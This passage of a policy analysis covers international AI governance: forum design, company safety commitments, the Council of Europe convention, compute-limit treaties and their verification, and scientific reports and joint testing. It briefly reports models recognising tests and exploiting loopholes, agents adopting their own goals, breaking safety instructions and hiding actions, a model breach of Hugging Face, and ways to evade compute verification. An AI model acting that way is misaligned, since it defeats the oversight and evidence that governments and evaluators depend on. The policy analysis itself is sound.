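The scores overstate the value of any forum whose members attend without cooperating. The United States belongs to the UN but has told the Security Council that it will not accept global governance. If the five US developers are not counted for the UN, its total with equal weights falls to 0.50, below that of the summits. A strict scorer might discount the summits as well, since the United States refused to sign in Paris. The Paris coalition's score is too low, because four of the ten developers signed the declaration themselves, twice the number reflected in its score for home states.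 A government using this method should therefore discuss which developers to count for each forum before it discusses the weights.

### Starting small

The best argument for a small coalition is that each added country makes it less likely that all will accept a demanding clause, such as mandatory outside tests. If each country has a 90 per cent chance of accepting and decides independently, the chance that all accept is about 39 per cent with nine countries, 5 per cent with 28 and 0.2 per cent with 58. In reality countries influence each other, so the true odds for a large group are better than this, particularly once a big power has agreed. But the odds still fall as the group grows, which fits what happened at the summits, where the hosts asked less of countries as more of them signed.

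A small group can also grow. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160 members. Advocates of small AI coalitions should be careful with this precedent, because the trade agreement's founders included the United States, by far the largest market, which gave outsiders a strong reason to join. The Paris governments have no comparable incentive to offer, though some of their supporters want to create one. In November 2025 two Paris Peace Forum officials co-signed a call for "mid-sized economies" to work together on frontier models, according to the Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), which warns that countries without such models or the hardware to train them will face "dependence and weakness". A shared model would give the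 coalition some influence, but it would also make its members developers with an interest in lenient rules.

The legitimacy objection is that a few governments would be writing rules for risks that everyone bears. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued at the Barbados summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of processors to give countries without large data centres some computing power. In their final text, they asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Exclusion creates practical problems as well as unfairness, because countries that cannot run a test must trust the coalition's result, and governments have less reason to enforce a standard they had no part in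 writing.

Small coalitions usually answer the objection that they exclude other countries by saying that anyone may join later, but this is a weak answer if newcomers can only sign what the founders wrote. Sierra Leone and Bahrain signed the declaration in Paris, but their signatures do not make it an African or Arab declaration. A coalition could make a better offer by letting later members amend the technical annexes, paying for evaluators from poorer countries to take part in tests, and setting a date for presenting the results to the Global Dialogue. The objection would still apply to limits on training, where the excluded countries would have the most to gain or lose. It is much less serious for a shared test format, because any country can ignore a format it dislikes.

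On balance, the Paris signatories should start with the repository and the standard format, and leave institutions and limits to a forum that includes the United States and China. They can do the first two without either government's permission, and three of the leading American companies have already signed.

### Signs that a forum is failing

The absence of key states is the easiest warning sign to spot, but which states are key depends on the task. The G7 could agree on reporting terms without China, but an agreement to limit training without China would leave the members bearing the whole burden. A state can also attend without committing to anything, so a negotiator should record what each government has agreed to do rather than who attended.

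A forum lacks direction if it has no date for its next meeting, or has a date but no task. The Paris Declaration has no follow-up date. The Geneva summit has a date, but governments still have to settle what they will decide there. A useful test is whether an official can name the document due at the next meeting and the person writing it.

Lack of staff matters most between meetings. The nine Paris governments could solve this cheaply by asking one of their testing institutes to run the repository with a few seconded officials. If nobody has that job by the spring, the promise will probably go unfulfilled, like the Seoul promise to set thresholds.

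The easiest sign of a weakening forum to miss is a promise left out of the next meeting's text. The number of signatures can rise at the same time, so the host will often present the meeting as a success. A tedious remedy that works for any forum is to begin each meeting with a list of what the last one promised and have each government report whether it delivered, failed or changed its mind.

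## Choosing how binding the commitments are and how they are checked

The ministers who promised risk thresholds in Seoul faced no consequences when the next summit dropped the thresholds. Governments can make a promise harder to drop by giving it a stronger legal form, but stronger forms take longer to negotiate and usually attract fewer signatories. The table lists the main options, from weakest to strongest.

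| Form | Example | Who must comply | Consequence of a breach | Time to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Nobody | Embarrassment at most | 11 weeks |
| Company pledge | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that sign | Public criticism | One summit, with the main promise due about nine months later |
| Declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments that sign | Criticism from other governments | Two months |
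| Framework convention | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Governments that ratify | Talks between the parties | Five years to signature; apparently not yet in force |
| Treaty limiting development | Proposals only | Governments that ratify, and developers through national law | Sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council or a remote halt, depending on the proposal | None adopted |

One way to choose is to ask how much anyone would gain by breaking a commitment while everyone else kept it. Once governments share a definition of an incident, hardly anyone gains by using a different one, so a declaration is enough. A developer that kept training while its rivals had stopped could gain a great deal, as in the two-country game, so a limit on training needs penalties and checks. Outside tests before release fall in between, because skipping them would usually save a developer weeks.

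### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presented them as an agreement that extended to companies in China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed to release details of their thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025.

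METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the resulting documents. The next table draws on its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which describes them as of December 2025.

| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 20 |
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Included conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Included conditions for halting development | 8 |
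| Included both | 6 |

Six of the eight companies without a framework had published nothing relevant: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but neither document is the promised framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework according to the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments.

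The six companies with both halting conditions were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Future of Life Institute found that the first four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. This condition creates an assurance game, in which each company would stop only if its rivals did. It shows what a company would need from a treaty, but if every company adopts it, none will stop first.

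Most of the published documents are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and left unclear who would decide. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

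The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The standard is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents to learn from. A more useful figure may be 54 per cent, which a company would score if it copied the best practice of any peer on every criterion. That is triple the median score. Governments that want better frameworks could start by circulating a list of those best practices, particularly on governance, where the gap between the median and the best is widest.

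Companies' record on earlier pledges suggests that voluntary commitments work unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. The Forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may have helped its members, but they are also large companies under close scrutiny, so the gap doesn't show that joining an association makes a company keep its pledges.

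Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher and dating from February 2026 onwards. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for weakening its commitments on pauses, although it still gave Anthropic its highest overall grade. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science of testing is changing quickly. But Stelling and colleagues point out that companies often publish no reasons for a change, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A modest remedy would be to require a public explanation and, say, 60 days' notice before a weaker clause takes effect.

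National law can make these documents more binding. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine. This could encourage lawyers to word frameworks so loosely that developers cannot break them. The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

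### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest set of promises is even less demanding. In September 2026 King Charles III met AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks with participants and published ten principles on 4 December. These include keeping humans accountable where the stakes are highest, treating caution at the frontier as common sense, and sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The text also acknowledges "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

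*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) presents the principles as a way to frame values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, but the announcement does not list any company as a signatory. It would be hard to show that a company had broken the principles, or that it had ever accepted them. The Seoul promise was voluntary, but it called for a specific document by a set date, so METR could count how many companies kept it.

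The principles may still help if they prepare companies for more binding commitments. ABC News reports that Prime Minister Burnham wants world leaders to ratify Britain's proposed AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Eleven months is enough time to agree on a declaration, but a treaty would have to be very short, and most governments would still need approval at home after the summit.

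### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, took much longer to produce its AI convention. Its experts began studying the idea in 2019, another committee took over in 2022, and the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

A government that ratifies the convention must ensure that public authorities, and private bodies acting for them, follow seven principles when they develop or use AI. These include transparency, accountability and equality. It must also ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed, and that people can challenge decisions that affect them. None of these duties depends on how capable a model is, and the convention has no test for dangerous capabilities.

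For other private companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Offering both options probably made it easier for governments with different views on regulating business to sign the same text. It also means that two parties can both comply while placing very different duties on the same frontier developer.

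The exemptions matter even more for frontier safety. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems that nobody can use yet is mostly exempt too. A frontier model that a military uses, or that a developer keeps in its own laboratory for testing, could therefore fall outside the convention entirely.

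If a government breaks its obligations, the other parties can raise the matter at their regular conference and try to negotiate a settlement. No international court can fine the government, and companies are bound only by national law.

Albania signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

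The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date on which the convention took effect for the EU, which suggests that it is not yet in force. It also shows no ratification by Canada or Japan. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth came on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, more than seven years after work began. A frontier treaty could use the same structure, with general duties first and a conference to develop them, but the same pace would be too slow if models keep improving at anything like the present rate.

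### Treaties that would limit development

Under the convention, developers may train models of any size. Several researchers and campaigners want a treaty that would restrict training above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues compare proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The proposals would affect the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier comparison of national laws quite differently.

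| Proposal | Thresholds | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Regulation above 10²¹; one multinational laboratory above 10²⁴ | Only the multinational laboratory could train it |
| Bilge | One joint laboratory above 10²³; a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Only the joint laboratory could train it, and with about 4% more compute nobody could |
| Trager and colleagues | Regulation above 10²⁴ | A company could train it under agreed safety rules |
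| PauseAI | Regulation above 10²⁵ | A company could continue only if test results allowed it |

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Every developer training a model above a compute threshold would undergo audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Most training would continue, so the treaty would be easier to accept than a fixed ban. But governments would have to give their safety institutes powers that most institutes lack, and allow foreign experts to help stop a domestic company's most valuable project.

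Much would also depend on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous or shown to be safe. As the review explains, Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. If an audit is inconclusive, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under theirs. Many audits of frontier models are likely to be inconclusive, so negotiators should settle the burden of proof before they argue over the threshold.

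In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute objects that this support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on the same terms, which each can verify. The companies had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Only governments can supply most of those terms, starting with verification.

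### How to check a compute limit

Verification of a compute limit relies on the fact that large training runs need many specialised chips, which a few firms make and which use a lot of electricity. The number of chips is roughly

chips = limit ÷ (operations per second × share of time in productive use × seconds)

A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in a 90-day run if it is in productive use 40 per cent of the time. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the thresholds in the proposals and laws correspond to very different physical sites.

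| Limit (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1, for about 29 days | 1.4 kW |
| 10²³ | 32 | 45 kW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |

A training run of 10²¹ FLOP needs about as much power as a hair dryer, so no inspectorate could find every one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a large industrial building. The lowest thresholds would formally cover more risky models, but governments could not enforce them by looking for large sites. Newer chips are several times faster, so every run in the table would need fewer chips.

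Checking a limit starts with a declaration in which each government lists its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, the owners, and any planned training run near the limit. A government that cheats can leave things out, but a false declaration gives other governments a specific claim to disprove. This is why arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow also relied on declarations. Each side declared its missiles and launchers, and inspectors visited sites to compare the declared numbers with what they found. The same method works for chips because they are also physical objects that inspectors can count and identify.

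Other governments can then compare the declared chips with production and sales records. If manufacturers shipped a million chips to a country and its government declares 800,000, that government must explain where the other 200,000 went. This check works best while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. It misses smuggled chips, chips sold before anyone kept good records, and chips that a country makes for itself and doesn't report.

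Satellite images and electricity data can help find undeclared data centres, since large ones need cooling equipment and a strong grid connection. A developer can avoid attention by splitting a training run across several smaller sites, although slow connections between sites make training less efficient. A power station next to the data centre can hide its electricity use from the grid operator, but its heat can still be detected.

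None of this shows what the chips are being used for. The comparison with missiles fails here because a launcher has one obvious purpose, while the same chips can be switched from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. On the assumptions above, a one-gigawatt data centre holds about 700,000 chips and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days. If its owner secretly diverted 5 per cent of the chips, the building would look the same from outside and the run would take about 81 days.

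Inspectors therefore need records of use. A developer could keep logs for each chip and save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, rerun the calculations from one saved copy and check that they arrive at the next. They need not check everything. If the owner has diverted 5 per cent of the chips and inspectors examine 60 at random, the chance that they pick at least one diverted chip is

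1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. This works only if the records of a diverted chip look wrong, so the developer must be unable to forge them, and it does nothing about chips at an undeclared site. Developers will also worry that inspectors could steal the model or learn trade secrets. A neutral facility that both sides have checked could do the reruns, but negotiators would have to agree on its equipment as well.

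A stronger option is to build the control into the hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would make cheating much harder on the chips it covered, but it would not cover chips already in use unless owners replaced or modified them. A government would also have to trust that a rival would not withhold its key during an unrelated dispute.

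Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as an instruction to split a run so that each part stays under the limit. They need protection, which companies do not reliably provide. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish whistleblowing policies, and found that Meta undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The secure channels promised in the Paris Declaration would help inside the signatory countries, but would do little for an engineer on a secret government project who risks prison for speaking to foreigners.

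Under the aviation model described earlier, an international body could audit how well each government inspects its own data centres, and leave most inspections to that government. This would need far fewer international staff. But a country can refuse to let a foreign airline land, whereas it may not notice when someone abroad uses a dangerous model against it. Aviation-style audits therefore suit routine rules on testing and security better than limits that a government has a strong reason to break.

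### How limits end

A limit on training has drawbacks, including delayed medical and economic benefits, and the danger it addresses may shrink as safety research improves. Governments will want to know how the limit ends before they accept it. Finke looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes: the START nuclear arms treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the ozone agreements. None of them includes conditions for ending the regime entirely. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the goal is met.

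Finke assumes a treaty between the NATO states and China that caps training compute, and compares conditions for raising the cap. Finke judges each condition by whether it reflects the true level of risk, leaves governments some control, is easy to verify and has worked before, in descending order of weight.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
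|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A later body decides | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

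Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to withstand AI's effects, is the only option that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without anyone defeating its safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that raised the cap after the first result would have relied on misleading evidence. Requiring an absence of incidents would be no safer, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately, and a quiet period under the cap may not predict what would happen without it.

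Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on them by the end of the five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. The idea adapts the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on cuts. AI moves faster, so the limit would apply from the first day and only the conditions for relaxing it would be settled later.

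The plan is sensible, but it postpones the hardest question, which is why the last row of the table has no grade for accuracy. It also seems to let the limit lapse if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension, so a government that wants to be free of the limit could refuse both and wait. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could be enough to approve the next phase. This would stop one government from blocking agreement, but it would bind governments that voted against it, and some might refuse to join on those terms.

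### Working out the notice period

The recommended treaty would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The parties would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but Finke chooses four because the quickest completed frontier facility took about that long. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in one study have shorter notice periods.

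Four months leaves no time to spot the site. Suppose a party notices construction after two months, gives notice the same day, and has a data centre of the same size ready.

| Month | Country outside the treaty | Party that withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts building | |
| 2 | | Notices the site and gives notice |
| 4 | Starts a three-month training run | |
| 6 | | Leaves the treaty and starts the same run |
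| 7 | Finishes training | |
| 9 | | Finishes training |

The party finishes two months late. If it has three times as many chips, it can finish in one month and catch up. The right notice period therefore depends on how early the parties can detect construction, how large their existing lead is, and how fast anyone can build. Better monitoring would allow longer notice, which would give the remaining parties more time to respond or to persuade the country to stay. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

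### Sovereignty, secrecy and better algorithms

Governments that reject global governance will object that a treaty would let foreigners decide what their companies may build. One reply is that states have accepted intrusive checks when they feared the alternative enough. Finke cites nuclear inspections, which had no precedent when governments agreed to them. Time limits and withdrawal clauses also let governments end their commitments. These replies answer the objection for governments that already regard frontier AI as comparable to nuclear war, but give others little reason to join.

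A withdrawal clause also weakens the treaty. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, an exit that many other parties still do not recognise. Even without such a clause, the general law of treaties sometimes lets a government withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks that a country outside the treaty catching up in AI might qualify. The parties would therefore have to rely on the consequences of leaving to deter withdrawal, and in Finke's pessimistic scenario the main consequence is damage to a country's reputation.

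Secret development is a more practical worry. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, as Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged, and the convention has no inspectorate to settle accusations of cheating. A compute treaty with declarations, chip records and inspections would make breaches much easier to detect, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is hard to hide from all three at once. Nobody yet has a good answer for a government that patiently builds up undeclared chips and trains more slowly. With 8,000 of the chips in the example, it would need about a year to complete a run of that size. A treaty can make cheating slower and more expensive, and the parties would have to decide whether the delay gives them enough time to respond.

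The third objection is that better algorithms undermine any fixed cap. Finke accepts that a cap would not pause AI development, since better methods and data would still improve the models built under it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, as in the earlier example, it falls by a factor of 32 over the five years of the recommended treaty. Developers under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could then build models that would take 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. The Washington Naval Treaty had a similar weakness. It limited the weight and guns of warships, but navies designed more capable ships within those limits.

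The usual reply is to lower the cap regularly. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. To keep abilities constant in this example, the cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years. A 90-day run of that size needs about 1,000 of the chips described above, compared with 32,000 at the start, so each reduction makes secret development easier. A cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but by how much is uncertain.

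Finke suggests that governments may eventually be able to limit abilities directly, for instance by banning systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Governments would then not have to keep adjusting a compute cap, but they would need a definition of those abilities that holds up even when developers have a strong incentive to get around it, and no such definition exists yet.

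## Building shared evidence through scientific reports and joint tests

A treaty that limited what models can do, instead of how much compute developers use, would depend on measurements that rival governments all accept. Governments currently build shared evidence by asking scientists to assess existing research and by having their testing institutes run the same tests and compare results. A scientific assessment can cover many risks, but it is limited to what researchers have already studied. Joint tests produce new data, though only about a few models and tasks.

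### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give governments a common evidence base. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, leads the work. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat. The second full edition came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025.

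The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has more than 30 writers. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to advisers nominated by governments, senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide which comments to accept and make no policy recommendations. This arrangement keeps diplomats from softening the findings but also leaves every government free to ignore them.

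According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. China did, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, did not. Although many of the writers work at American universities, the United States therefore has no official stake in the conclusions.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Its main conclusions include:

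- In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Models more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.
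- Every known safeguard has significant gaps, and several layers of safeguards work better than one.

The conclusion about models recognising tests matters most here, because it weakens the evidence that governments can get from testing, jointly or alone.

The report's contributors acknowledge that they differ on some points, and they leave several large questions open. AI progress could stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply by 2030. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace those that AI eliminates. It is also unclear whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, and how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds back someone who wants a biological weapon. The last question affects what governments should require, because a model that gives good laboratory advice is less alarming if materials are the main obstacle.

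Bengio's team also publishes shorter updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management three months before the full report.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus, alongside the Global Dialogue. The panel's mandate is broader than the Safety Report's because it covers AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its risks. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

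The General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that the United States insisted on a recorded vote and that there was an objection that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. Two of the Secretary-General's nominees were nevertheless American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

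People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have much less control over the AI panel's text.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Climate change |
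| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of developing countries, describes how the panel got this design. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

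Governments that approve the IPCC's summary can hardly dispute it afterwards, but approval is slow and has become more political. The IPCC's six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. The UN panel can publish quickly, but a government that dislikes a finding can point out that it never approved it.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety and the economy. On 21 September, the panel published a thematic brief on the OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The members were more worried that current training can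 produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, though they did not predict a severe loss of control. They released the brief unedited, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The two bodies seem to disagree about loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk. In September, Bengio said that the three conditions for it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Models had improved in between, but the definitions also differ. The Safety Report defines loss of control as nobody having a clear way to regain control, while the UN brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. An incident that people eventually stop might meet the UN definition but not the Safety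 Report's, so negotiators who quote either finding should include its definition.

When the two bodies do agree, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

### What the reports have changed in policy

These reports have probably had a modest effect on policy so far, though it is hard to trace. The EU had adopted its AI Act before the first full edition of the Safety Report appeared in January 2025. The Paris summit dropped the Seoul thresholds only weeks later. The second edition came out just before the Delhi summit, which did not make safety its focus. The UN panel timed its brief better, two days before the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, but the United States and Russia still did not move towards global rules.

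The reports are still useful despite this record. Two governments can agree that a model might help a novice make a weapon and still disagree about whether to delay its release. Shared evidence settles only the first question, but that stops negotiators from disguising a difference in values as a dispute about facts. Governments could get more out of the reports by publicly replying to each edition within, say, 90 days, stating which findings they accept and what they will do about them. A government that chose to do nothing would then have to explain why.

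### The Network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a safety or security institute or a similar government office. The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States was its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The UK is its coordinator for 2026. China is not a member.

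The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members' four original priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. In December 2025 the members adopted the network's new name and shifted their focus to the science of evaluation. Measurement is easier to agree on than safety, particularly for a US government that dislikes international rules. But if the network only measures, it might report that a model succeeded in 42 of 100 attempts to break into a system, and each government would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

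Members also met in San Diego in 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the results. They agreed that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check transcripts for problems and report uncertainty. They did not settle which findings to keep secret or how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than the model alone.

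The Network completed its first best-practice document, intended for outside evaluators, at its members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document builds on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four subjects: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at the level the test is meant to measure, and keeping logs and fixing errors. The next documents will focus on agents. The guidance is not binding, but much of it addresses problems the institutes had encountered themselves.

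### What the joint exercises found

The institutes have run three joint exercises, the third in two parts. They mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so the scores are better evidence about the testing methods than about the models.

| | First (2024) | Second (2025) | Third (2025), leaks and fraud | Third (2025), hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated parts | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, EU, Australia |
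| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open | Two unnamed open models |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 hacking challenges |
| Main runs per task | Not stated | One | One | Ten |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | People and an AI judge | People and two AI judges | Whether the agent solved the challenge |

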